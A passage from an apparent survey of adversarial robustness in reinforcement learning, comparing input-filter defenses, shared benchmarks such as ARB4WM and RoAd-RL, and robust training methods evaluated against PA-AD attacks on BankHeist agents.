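JPEG compression and a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbors, recovered the most return when the attacker ignored them. Both recovered much less when the attacker computed gradients through them or through an approximation. Random noise lost less of its effect under adaptive attack, but that effect was small to begin with, and the noise sometimes lowered the return further. Filters helped most in a task where a robot arm slides a plate and least in pole balancing, where blurring can hide the pole's exact angle.

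### Shared tests for agents

*ARB4WM* is a step towards a standard test because it fixes the agents, tasks and attacks, and includes adaptive attacks on filters. It doesn't include robustly trained agents or learned adversaries, so it can't show whether the defenses in this field work. *RoAd-RL* compares more defenses, but its attacks don't take those defenses into account.

RobustBench's approach would be hard to apply directly to reinforcement learning. Its attacks need no tuning for each classifier, while a learned adversary has to be tuned for each agent. RobustBench also accepts only classifiers that give the same answer each time and don't run an optimization for each input, rules that would exclude smoothed agents and some diffusion defenses.

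Even the game can differ between papers. The SA-DQN and RADIAL agents see one Atari frame at a time, where agents usually see four, and SA-DQN chooses among at most six actions in games that allow 18. Sun and colleagues point out that both simplifications can make robust training easier. They trained agents for BankHeist without them, using A2C, an algorithm similar to A3C:

| Training | Clean return | PA-AD, 1/255 | PA-AD, 3/255 |
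|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,228 | 436 | 284 |
| On FGSM attacks | 948 | 704 | 521 |
| On MAD attacks | 743 | 529 | 403 |
| With SA-DQN's kind of penalty | 1,029 | 836 | 644 |
| Against PA-AD | 1,076 | 862 | 757 |

Every defense kept part of its benefit here, including retraining on simple gradient attacks, which had done poorly on robots. At the smaller budget, the penalty worked almost as well as training against PA-AD.

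Such comparisons are much more reliable when the original agents have been published. Sun and colleagues could attack the original SA-DQN and RADIAL agents because the developers had released them. Andam and colleagues tested versions they had rebuilt, so the low scores they measured are weaker evidence about the original agents.
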